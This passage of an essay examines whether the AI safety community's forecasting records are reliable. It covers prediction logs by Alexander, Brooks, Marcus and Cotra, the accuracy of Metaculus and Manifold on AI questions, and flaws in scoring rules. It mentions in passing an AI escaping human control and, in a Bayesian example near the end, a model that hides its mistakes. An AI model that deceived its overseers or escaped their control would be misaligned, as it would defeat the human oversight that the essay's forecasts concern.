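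Calibration practice improves people's scores on the practice questions, but it is less clear that it improves their other judgments. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Training had better results with real forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, where less than an hour of it improved participants' Brier scores on world politics by roughly 6% to 11%. But that training also covered how to find base rates and combine opinions, so the result doesn't show that trivia practice helps. A good score on a calibration app is therefore weak evidence that someone's forecasts about AI are well calibrated.

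### Scott Alexander's log

Alexander has published a list of predictions nearly every year since 2014 and graded each list after the year ended. In 2017, Bryan Caplan, the economist behind the Betting Norm, wrote on Econlib that such scrupulous rationality "does approach the divine".

Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* has 100 items. Alexander chose them himself and gave each a probability, almost always a multiple of ten. Some were about the pandemic, politics, the economy and technology, but 57 were about his blog, friends, work and private life, such as whether he would weigh under 200 pounds. To grade them, he turned every forecast below 50% into its opposite, so that a 10% chance of something became a 90% chance that it wouldn't happen. He then grouped the forecasts by probability and counted how many in each group came true. He did the same with 108 items in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading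 My 2021 Predictions*. The table gives his counts for each year, with the totals in the last column.

| Stated probability | Right in 2020 | Right in 2021 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 41% |
| 60% | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 50% |
| 70% | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 74% |
| 80% | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 76% |
| 90% | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 87% |
| 95% or 99% | too few to judge | 8 of 8 | – |

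Alexander called himself overconfident in 2020 and very slightly underconfident in 2021. Either verdict could partly reflect luck. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 claims at 90%, the expected number that come true is 18, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 1.3. This forecaster gets 16 or fewer right about one time in eight. An overconfident forecaster, whose 90% claims come true only 80% of the time, gets 18 or more right about one time in five. With 100 claims, the two forecasters are easier to tell apart, because the first averages 90 correct and the second 80, with standard deviations of 3 and 4.

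Small probabilities are harder to check. Someone who makes 100 claims at 1% should expect one to come true. If such claims come true 3% of the time instead, about a fifth of such logs will still contain at most one claim that came true.

These calculations also assume that each claim succeeds or fails independently, and Alexander's didn't. He traced most of his mistakes in 2020 to expecting lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and not foreseeing the dispute with the *New York Times* that led him to take down his old blog. He wondered whether this excused him. If most years are normal and a few are very strange, a forecaster who can't tell in advance which is coming should look slightly underconfident in the normal years and badly overconfident in the strange ones. His results fit this pattern, since he was about 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020. The logic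 is sound, but checking it would take several strange years, and until then any overconfident forecaster could make the same excuse.

Alexander also judges his own predictions. He drops items that he finds confusing or whose conditions were never met, and he included 103 of the 108 items for 2021 in his groups. One of these was a 40% forecast of a new coronavirus variant against which no existing vaccine would be "more than 50% effective". After the Omicron variant appeared, he counted this as having happened. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten asked whether he meant effective against infection or against death, and whether a booster counted. He agreed that the wording was ambiguous and said he had gone by infection. That was a reasonable choice, but he made it after he knew the outcome.

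Alexander's readers also argue every year about the 50% row. Any yes-or-no forecast can be worded two ways, such as "Trump wins re-election" and "Trump does not win re-election". At 70%, the forecaster's opinion determines which wording counts as the prediction, but at 50% the choice is arbitrary. Alexander got 2 of his 9 even-odds claims right in 2020, and would have got 7 with the same beliefs if he had worded them all the other way round. He conceded the point in the introduction to his 2019 results on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), but he keeps making such predictions because he is 50-50 about some things. One commenter defends them because a persistent imbalance would reveal a bias in how the forecaster words questions. A tally over several years came to 30 right out of 65, which shows little sign of such a bias.

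This is a problem with the calibration graph, however, not with the forecasts. The Brier score works for a 50% forecast as it does for any other, and a 50% forecast can be bold if everybody else thinks the favourite is certain to win.

### Choosing your own questions

Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who writes about forecasting and AI, has a more serious objection. Alexander writes his own questions, and anyone who does so can get a perfect calibration graph without saying anything useful. If half of your 75% claims are certainties and the other half are coin flips, 75% of them will come true. You may do this without meaning to cheat, because you didn't notice that the two halves were different.

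Mowshowitz found an example of this in Alexander's forecasts for 2019, which gave Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders, Kamala Harris and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the Democratic field at the end of the year. If one of the four leads, a quarter of those forecasts come true, and they look well calibrated. Mowshowitz thought it absurd to rate a former vice president no higher than a congressman best known for narrowly losing a Senate race. Alexander answered that Biden hadn't yet said he would run, that Biden's odds were even lower in the betting markets, and that he had made money by betting on Biden soon afterwards. He also defended calibration as one of the few checks available for questions with no market, such as whether he would be happier if he quit his job.

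That seems a good defence of the log as a tool for self-improvement, but the log is less useful to an outsider who wants to know whether to believe the forecaster. Mowshowitz himself treats calibration as a minimum standard. He also wants to compare a forecaster's probabilities with a market's or a rival's on the same questions, and to examine the reasoning behind them.

Such an examination can reveal inconsistencies that a calibration graph can't. For 2021 Alexander gave a 60% chance that a major organisation from the rationalist community (the circle around LessWrong) would leave the San Francisco Bay Area. He also gave a 20% chance to each of three destinations for one such organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group that Yudkowsky co-founded. A reader pointed out that these add up to 60%, which leaves no chance that any other organisation would move instead.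 Alexander agreed that he had probably messed up. Of the unredacted items in either log, these questions about an office move came closest to AI.

Alexander's record looks less impressive when compared with others' forecasts on the same questions. A LessWrong user scored the 2021 forecasts and found that Mowshowitz had beaten Alexander and that prediction markets had beaten both, though Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's numbers first. Alexander and two amateur statisticians then asked 508 people the same 71 questions about 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023), Alexander finished at the 54th percentile, while the median superforecaster did better than 84% of the other participants. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have finished at the 11th percentile. The others could see Alexander's answers before giving theirs, which put him at a disadvantage.

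LessWrong users as a group didn't do significantly better than anyone else. The site tries to teach people to reason in probabilities, so this is fairly direct evidence that belonging to the community doesn't make someone a good forecaster. But the evidence covers only quick guesses, because the rules allowed at most five minutes of research per question.

Some members do have strong records. Peter Wildeford, who helps lead an AI policy institute, came 20th in that contest and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, first out of 2,975 in a later one. A single high placing would be weaker evidence of skill. In Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a blogger reports coming 2nd out of 838 in one quarterly tournament and 552nd out of 709 in the next.

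A contest also brings back the incentive problem that proper scoring rules are supposed to solve. If only the top places matter, forecasters have a reason to take risks. The winner for 2022 made several forecasts more extreme than his actual beliefs, hoping that Russia would invade Ukraine and that the invasion would move inflation and asset prices. A research analyst at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, finished 8th after saying in his entry that he was being overconfident on purpose. Contests have at least taken the choice of questions away from the forecaster. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), readers suggest the questions, and everyone is scored on the forecasts they have in place on one January evening.

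### "Beware boasting"

Premise 4 is about the whole community, not only its keenest forecasters. Jotto999 (2022) challenged it on LessWrong itself, in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Jotto999 compares some AI forecasters to a financial pundit who constantly warns of trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls, and argues that to earn prestige as forecasters, people must register their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that others agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

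Jotto999 mainly criticised Yudkowsky. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, had moved their predicted dates for advanced AI several years closer after some impressive new systems came out. Yudkowsky mocked them for updating in "excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had taken years earlier. Jotto999 thought this implied that Yudkowsky was the better forecaster, although he had never published a forecast that could be compared with theirs. Yudkowsky had said he didn't publish forecasts because he feared that his stated probabilities would be "stupider than my intuitions" and that dates would be bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, as Tetlock found, and that Yudkowsky was already upsetting people by telling them they were doomed.

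Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the well-known AI scenario *AI 2027*, thought the charge was exaggerated because Yudkowsky had never explicitly said he had a great track record. In response, Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also believed that his own forecasts of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people in all areas), were better than those on Metaculus. But he admitted he had no record to prove it, because the questions hadn't resolved, and said it was reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

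Yudkowsky replied that one of his jibes had been a successful prediction. In April 2022 he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years, implying that it would move again, and within a month it moved about as far again. Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, objected that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. A third commenter pointed out that a five-year shift within three years was likely anyway. The forecast did later shift by at least that much, going from 2036 to 2043 between July and September 2022 and later returning to 2038.

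Yudkowsky had also claimed to have done better than Robin Hanson in a 2008 debate about whether a small project could suddenly build an overwhelmingly powerful AI. The commenters tried to grade the debate. One noted that Hanson had wrongly expected AI to use CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before it could learn from ordinary human writing, as language models now do. Paul Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky's view had held up better overall, but thought the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked even less plausible now that AI projects cost billions. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2. Ten months later another user counted 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his position.

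This discussion was careful and honest, but it didn't produce a score. Without agreed questions, each commenter had to decide which parts of the debate mattered most, and they disagreed.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that he was right not to give numbers. One said that a safety advocate can't gain by giving dates, because if he is right everybody is dead, and if he is wrong critics will use the dates to discredit him. Another user replied that this applies equally to Yudkowsky's warnings of doom, which he makes anyway. Elizabeth van Nostrand made the better argument that questions precise enough to score cover only a small part of what matters, and that people can have valuable ideas about the future without being good at such questions. She added that precise forecasts are much harder to fake. Her argument is a reason to excuse someone for having no track record, but outsiders still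 have no reason to treat that person as if they had one.

David Manheim wrote in a later review of the post that almost none of the confidence in predictions, even among rationalists, is based on calibration data, and that relatively few people in the community have significant track records. This is one member's impression, not a survey, but it fits the rest of the thread, where even Yudkowsky's supporters defended him without citing a scored record.

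### Logs kept by sceptics

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, doubts the grander claims about AI and keeps a log too. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He labelled each one "no earlier than" a certain year, "by" a certain year, or "not in my lifetime". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions have "held up pretty well", though he was a little too optimistic overall.

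This is a good record by Jotto999's standards, but it has one large gap because the predictions have no probabilities. Readers can't tell whether "no earlier than 2028" meant 60% or 99% confidence, so they can't check Brooks's calibration. Narrow and easy successes also count equally. Brooks said electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was under 8.5%. Someone who had named a much later year would have been closer to the truth but received the same mark.

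Like Alexander, Brooks has to decide what counts. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) describes a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but not in the form people had promised. For example, Waymo's taxis run without a driver on board, but remote staff can step in when a car has trouble, so he still wants credit for saying that truly driverless services would take longer. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on a distinction he added to his grading seven years after making the predictions. To his credit, he has also loosened a definition to his own disadvantage, by counting services like Waymo's as driverless when he grades his forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big US cities before 2028.

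Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, sorts his forecasts by how sure he is. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* lists them under high, medium and low confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. That would be excellent calibration if "high confidence" meant about 95%, but he never gave a figure.

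Mowshowitz's complaint about easy questions also applies here. Marcus predicted that copyright lawsuits over AI would continue all year and that false statements by chatbots would continue to "haunt" the technology. Both were almost certain to come true. Other predictions were riskier, such as his forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had agreed with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. But many of his predictions were that things would stay roughly as they were. In most years that gives a forecaster a high success rate, much as Ann could have scored well in a desert by forecasting sunshine every day. Marcus does admit misses, and says he was "flat out wrong" about how much money investors would put into OpenAI.

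### Logs about AI

The annual State of AI Report has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions, which are graded in the next. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, the report counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Whether getting 48% fully right is a good result depends on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made, which a count of hits and misses doesn't show.

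Within the safety community, the most ambitious attempt is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might progress to superintelligence, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026) compares its first year with what happened, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, coding would be automated in 2028. The forecasters published figures that could turn out wrong and then reported that they were too fast, as premise 4 describes. But because a scenario is a single path with no probabilities attached, the comparison measures only its speed and can't show whether anyone is well calibrated.

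Ajeya Cotra's log comes closest to meeting all four of Jotto999's requirements. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. In December 2024 she answered eleven survey questions about the coming year, which other people had written and later resolved. She graded herself on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark (a standard test of AI ability). The exception was a set of hard mathematics problems. A week after she registered her forecast, the best score on them jumped from about 2% to 24%. Her worst miss was her prediction that the leading AI companies would be earning about $17 billion a year by December 2025. The survey's figure was $30.5 billion, though she suspects that the survey's baseline was too low.

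For 2026 Cotra published medians with a range around each. One was for METR's "time horizon", the length of programming task that the best AI completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. It stood at just under five hours, and she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. With ten months to go, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". Her best-known forecast, a 2020 report whose timeline for AGI centred on the 2050s, erred in the same direction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that date no longer seems plausible.

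Cotra's forecasts were too fast on benchmarks in 2025, but too slow on revenue, on software and in the 2020 report. These errors don't fit the suspicion a critic might have that people who worry about AI always expect it to arrive too soon. Eleven questions a year are enough to show the direction in which her forecasts tend to be wrong, but too few to establish her calibration.

Her list for 2026 also includes a 0.5% chance that AI systems escape human control so completely that even the US military couldn't stop them. Hardly any other yearly log gives a probability for something so close to doom. If it doesn't happen in 2026, her Brier score on that item will be 0.000025, and someone who had said 5% would get 0.0025, which is also nearly perfect. If 0.5% were the right figure every year, she would have to make this forecast for 200 years before she could expect the event to happen once.

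## What the Metaculus and Manifold records show about AI questions

One person's log usually has too few AI questions to establish calibration. Public forecasting platforms have many more, because thousands of people forecast the same questions year after year. Metaculus, which asks its users for probabilities, had collected more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions over 12 years, according to its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money on almost anything, including AI.

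### How a crowd's forecasts become one probability

According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site's "Community Prediction" is the median (the middle value) of its users' latest forecasts, with newer forecasts given more weight. If three people with equal weight forecast 20%, 60% and 80%, the Community Prediction is 60%. Forecasts by AI bots don't count towards it by default. Until November 2024, the site also had a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100% to correct for common biases.

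In late 2023, Metaculus replaced its points system with two scores derived from the log score, both explained in its *Scores FAQ*. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who always says 50%. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens and -132 if it doesn't. The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average of everyone else's on the same question, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero.

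On Manifold, a market's probability is the price of a Yes share, which pays 1 unit of play money, called mana, if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 0.40 mana therefore means a probability of 40%. A trader who thinks the event is 60% likely expects to gain 0.20 mana on each share at that price and so has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who are often right get richer and can move prices further.

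Both platforms publish data on their own accuracy. Manifold's page *Track Record and Accuracy* called its markets "very accurate" and noted that calibration stopped improving once a market had somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. *Manifold Markets isn't very good*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites self-measured Brier scores of 0.168 for Manifold and 0.111 for Metaculus, and says Manifold's prices are systematically too high. Those scores cover different questions, but *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compares the platforms on 64 questions that appeared on both. Metaculus scored 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. However, the analyst worked for Metaculus and hadn't chosen the questions at random, and Metaculus had many more forecasters on average.

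### Metaculus' AI record in 2023

In 2023, Metaculus analysed its AI forecasts in response to a claim that they were "near chance". The claim relied on the Community Prediction's Brier score of 0.237 on only some of the site's AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no AI questions, which had forecasts from 2,052 people, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

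The crowd did better on 88 questions that asked for a date or a quantity. Metaculus scored these by treating each answer as a series of yes-or-no forecasts ("will the figure be at most 10?", "at most 11?" and so on) and averaging their Brier scores. The Community Prediction scored 0.096, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

It's hard to say how good 0.207 is. Metaculus pointed out that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a worse score than that on any question whose chance is between 30% and 70%. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd facing these 64 questions scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. That is a fair answer to the charge of guessing, but the sample is too small to either establish perfect calibration or rule it out. Always saying 50% is also a weak baseline. In a similar set of Metaculus AI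 questions, about 37% of the events happened, so always saying 37% would have scored about 0.23, and the crowd's score was only about a tenth better than that.

Metaculus forecasts were less accurate on AI than on questions overall at the time. Its track-record page showed a score of 0.237 for AI and 0.126 for all questions together. Scores were worse a year before resolution, when the Community Prediction averaged 0.254 on AI, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, and 0.145 on all topics.

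However, only 13 AI questions had been open long enough to count. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, so a single surprise could have moved that average by almost 0.05. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 on the same 13 questions, which suggests that the more skilled forecasters knew something the median didn't reflect, though the sample is just as small. Only one AI question had a forecast made three years ahead.

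### Manifold's AI record in 2026

More recent evidence comes from a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, whose writer had an AI model download Manifold's resolved yes-or-no markets. The analysis gives a "skill score" for each of the 100 most common topics. It is

1 − Brier score / b(1 − b),

where b is again the share of events that happened, here within one topic. Someone who stated that share every time would get a skill score of 0, and a perfect forecaster would get 1. The table shows six topics, with Brier scores that follow from the published figures.

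| Topic | Markets | Events that happened | Brier score 3 days after opening | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill halfway through | Skill 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.171 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.172 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Sport | 3,412 | 41% | 0.201 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.181 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
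| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.196 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.164 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Forecasts on AI questions are no longer unusually poor on Manifold. Three days after markets opened, AI ranked 42nd of the 100 topics for forecasting skill, level with sport but well behind US politics. AI safety ranked 80th. These rankings don't show that Metaculus forecasts on AI have improved since 2023, because the two platforms have different questions.

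The writer removed markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders. A reader objected that nobody could have known either fact when the early prices were set, so the filter may have distorted the results. The writer agreed, tried to fix the problem, found it surprisingly hard, and decided to hide the post. The comparison between topics is probably more reliable than the exact figures, since the same filter applied to every topic.

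### Why the scores are hard to compare

The table shows that a raw Brier score can be misleading. AI safety has the best early Brier score of the six topics but the worst skill. Only about a quarter of the events in its markets happened, so a trader could score well by giving every event a low probability.

When the score is measured matters even more. Manifold's Brier score for AI questions falls from 0.181 three days after opening to about 0.08 three days before resolution, when the answer is often already in the news. *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of 0.025 for 7,661 markets on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Well-calibrated prices can achieve an average score of 0.025 only if most of them are already close to 0% or 100%. Such a score depends more on which markets the analyst chose and when the analyst checked them than on traders' foresight.

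Forecasters can also choose easy questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip every question whose true probability is between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. An honest forecast on any of those questions would, in expectation, worsen their average.

Long-term questions are scarce, and market prices are poor forecasts for them. On Manifold, the early price of a market that resolved about a year later carried essentially no information beyond how often such events happen. One reason for poor long-term prices is that traders' money is tied up until the market resolves. Suppose a market has ten years to run, and a trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere thinks the event has a 2% chance of happening. To her, 1 mana in ten years is worth about 0.61 now,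 so a No share, with its 98% chance of paying, is worth about 0.60. She will buy No only if the price of Yes is above 40%, and Yes only if its price is below about 1%. At any price in between, she does better by putting her mana elsewhere, even if she thinks the price is absurd. She could sell her shares early, but she would profit only if other traders had come to share her view.

This may help explain why Manifold's prices were about eight percentage points too high, on average, three days after opening. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the sample included 6,082 markets on people's New Year's resolutions for 2024, only 16% of which resolved Yes.

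A question clear enough to resolve may also not be the question people care about. Metaculus advises question writers against asking "When will the United States collapse?" and suggests asking for the country's score in a particular annual report on freedom. Anyone can look up that score, but a forecast of it isn't a forecast of collapse. Similarly, two real-money markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, gave an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would *announce* within the next calendar year that it had developed AGI, according to The Information. A company could make that announcement without having AGI, or develop AGI without announcing it.

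Metaculus doesn't score a question if the facts turn out to be unclear or the wording doesn't fit them. For example, it asked whether Russia would order a general mobilisation by January 2023. Russia ordered a partial one, which the question's definitions hadn't allowed for, so nobody received a score. If AI progress often takes forms that question writers didn't foresee, the published record will leave out some of the hardest cases.

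### When the formula rewards a false report

Reporting the probability you believe gives the best expected Brier score, but the proof of this applies only to a single forecast. Platforms let people update their forecasts over weeks or months, and some ways of averaging the resulting scores can make a dishonest forecast score better than an honest one. Sempere and Lawsen showed this for the averaging rule then in use on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, which ran on the same software.

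In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all, but the question stays open for the rest of the year before resolving No. A forecaster states p for the first two weeks and can safely say 0% after that. If the event happens, the question closes early and p determines the whole score, which is (1 − p)². If it doesn't happen, p counts for only 2 of the 52 weeks, and the score is (2/52)p². The expected score is therefore

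0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

This is lowest, and so best, when p is about 74%. The honest answer of 10% has an expected score of 0.081, while 74% has an expected score of 0.026. The rule penalizes a false alarm only lightly because it is averaged with the forecaster's scores over the 50 remaining weeks.

Questions about AI often ask whether something will happen before a deadline. They can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end, which creates this incentive. Metaculus avoids the flaw by always averaging scores over the full period it announced for the question. If the event happens early, the remaining time counts as a score of zero, so the first two weeks carry the same weight either way. Metaculus also credits Sempere, one of its critics, with first suggesting the idea behind the Peer score.

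In 2021, Metaculus forecasters could also climb the points table by copying the crowd on as many questions as possible, and at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the Community Prediction. Tournament prizes encouraged gambling. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament with five questions and 30 other players, in which a perfectly informed forecaster raised their chance of a top-three finish from 13.5% to 17.3% by misreporting on two questions. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens, and since March 2024 it has divided prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score. It describes this method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions.

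Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their reasoning, because sharing a good argument helps rivals catch up. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with a $50,000 prize, participants forecast so little in the first round that the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each person. One top-ten forecaster admitted to commenting less after realising that it was "better for me not to share". This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants forecasters to be accountable for their reasons as well as their results.

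### Real money and inside knowledge

Real money gives traders a stronger incentive to be right, but it also attracts people who already know the answer. The Information reports that companies were rushing to stop employees from using confidential information to bet on Polymarket and Kalshi. AI markets were very popular by then, and traders had bet nearly $10 million on the latest OpenAI model in one week.

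An employee who knows when an AI model will launch can make a market on the launch date more accurate by trading in it. That accuracy comes from inside information, so it is not evidence that the market could predict something nobody yet knows, such as whether a future system will be controllable. Outsiders may also stop trading if they expect to lose to insiders, and an employee with a large bet might try to influence the launch.

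False information can move prices too. Sempere and Lawsen recall a suspicious poll in 2017 that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. The price of a bet on the senator's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70 by the end of the day. A fake leak from an AI company could presumably move prices on AI questions in the same way.

### Whose record is it?

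Even a flawless platform record wouldn't directly support premise 4, which is about the AI safety community, not the platform's forecasters. The two groups overlap. Anthony Aguirre, for example, co-founded both Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI and other technologies. But the Community Prediction is a median of the forecasts people choose to submit, and people who give a high p(doom) may never have forecast there. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both disagreed with the Metaculus crowd, so neither can cite its record as evidence for his own forecasts.

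Regular users can't claim the Community Prediction's track record as their own either. Individual errors partly cancel out in a median, so the Community Prediction usually does better than most of its contributors, and it can be good even when a particular contributor's forecasts are poor.

The yearly AI survey that Cotra answered is more useful here because it scores individuals. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey as a way to track something like the worldview of *AI 2027*, in which AI automates its own research and becomes dangerous soon afterwards. In the LessWrong comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the organiser of the 2026 edition said that in the first year, people who expected AGI before 2030 had done about as well as people who expected it later. The organiser also warned that there were too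 few questions to trust the forecasters in second and third place. Expecting AGI early isn't the same as having a high p(doom), but this is the closest comparison of the two camps on these platforms and surveys.

### The dispute over whether forecasting is useful

That discussion took place under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post attacking forecasting from within effective altruism. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with its money and supplies much of the funding for AI safety. The post's writer had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year and had won a mid-five-figure sum on Polymarket. The writer estimates that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, mostly on platforms, tools and research. The writer says that other causes have got hens out of cages or saved lives from malaria, but knows of hardly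 any case in which a forecast demonstrably improved a decision. In the writer's view, forecasting survives because people who like being right enjoy it as a game and mistake activity such as moving an AI market from 57% to 53% for work.

Coefficient Giving, a large donor formerly called Open Philanthropy, had recently closed its forecasting fund, which made $15.9 million in grants in 2025. The donor could still support forecasting through its other funds.

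The fullest reply came from the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. *Comment on "Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It"* says the institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but most of the details are confidential. One public example is Coefficient Giving's call for better AI benchmarks, which the 2022 tournament helped inspire. The chief executive concedes that the impact has been "far from the dream" and that typical experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. The reply also argues that prediction markets give people poor incentives to forecast distant or improbable events, so paying experts and skilled forecasters directly is often more useful.

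Readers disagreed about whether this influence was desirable. One complained that the companies' policies were poor or ignored. The same reader called the tournament superforecasters' estimate of only about a 1% chance of extinction from AI "ludicrous" and said it shouldn't guide decisions. This position is awkward for anyone who wants good forecasting records to make p(doom) more credible, because it rejects the people with the best records when their answer is unwelcome.

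Other replies defended forecasting on different grounds. A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, thought it was too early to judge, but knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%. This person thought the main benefit of making a forecast is that an organisation has to ask clear questions and bring disagreements into the open. A commenter on LessWrong credited prediction markets with making election coverage more sensible, after many news outlets had given Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016.

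The critic seems right that the public evidence of better decisions is thin. Some of the best evidence may well be confidential, but outsiders can't check it, and a field that promises accountability can't reasonably ask them to take it on trust.

In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, the director of the Swift Centre, which helps organisations use forecasts, describes the obstacles to using them. Some of the British Treasury ministers the director used to advise couldn't read a graph properly, and officials were likely to send back a document containing a raw percentage for being too technical. When the director asked civil servants about large forecasting reports, most laughed and said they had no time to read them. Effective altruist organisations seldom changed their own decisions because of a forecast.

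The director still wants people to use numbers. In a meeting where everyone says "likely" or "perhaps", two people can appear to agree while one privately thinks 30% and the other 70%. Once they state the figures, they have to explain the gap. They get this benefit without waiting for an outcome, so it also applies to forecasts of extinction, but it comes from discussing their reasons and not from the score.

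## What a revised number shows

Premise 2 is that people who change a credence do so visibly. It may never be possible to score a forecast of AI catastrophe, but anyone can see the forecast change, and the changes can show whether the forecaster is handling evidence sensibly.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change a credence when evidence arrives. Suppose Carol has a credence of 10% in AI catastrophe, and researchers are about to test whether a new model hides its mistakes. Of 1,000 possible worlds that look the same to her so far, 100 end in catastrophe. She thinks the model would fail the test in 81 of those 100 worlds and in 189 of the other 900. If it fails, 270 worlds remain, of which 81 end in catastrophe, so her credence rises to 81/270, or 30%. If it passes, 730 worlds remain, of which 19 end in catastrophe, so her credence drops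 to 2.6%.

Carol's move from 10% to 30% makes sense only if a failed test is nearly four times as likely in worlds that end in catastrophe (81%) as in worlds that don't (21%). A critic can work out that ratio from her two numbers, and can dispute it if they think safe worlds also produce plenty of deceptive models. If Carol had gone from "may" to "could well", the critic would have no ratio to dispute, because those phrases are too vague to show whether her credence changed or by how much.

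*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the writer's estimate rose from 3.38% in about a year. The writer had originally assigned probabilities to 11 claims, which together implied a p(doom) of about 37.5%, and then cut that figure to 3.38% to allow for biases and omitted factors. Two decimal places are hard to take seriously, but the working is useful because readers can see that this elevenfold cut affected the estimate more than most of the 11 claims did, and can ask what justified it.

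### Which way the next revision will go

Before the test, Carol can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. She has a 27% chance of ending up at 30% and a 73% chance of ending up at 2.6%, which averages out at 10%. If the average were 15%, she ought to be at 15% already. Mathematicians call a series whose expected next value always equals its current value a martingale.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that you should never think it more than 50% likely that your credence will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone who puts the chance of AI doom at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith had noticed that people, himself included, became much more worried whenever a better model came out, although they could have predicted that better models would come.

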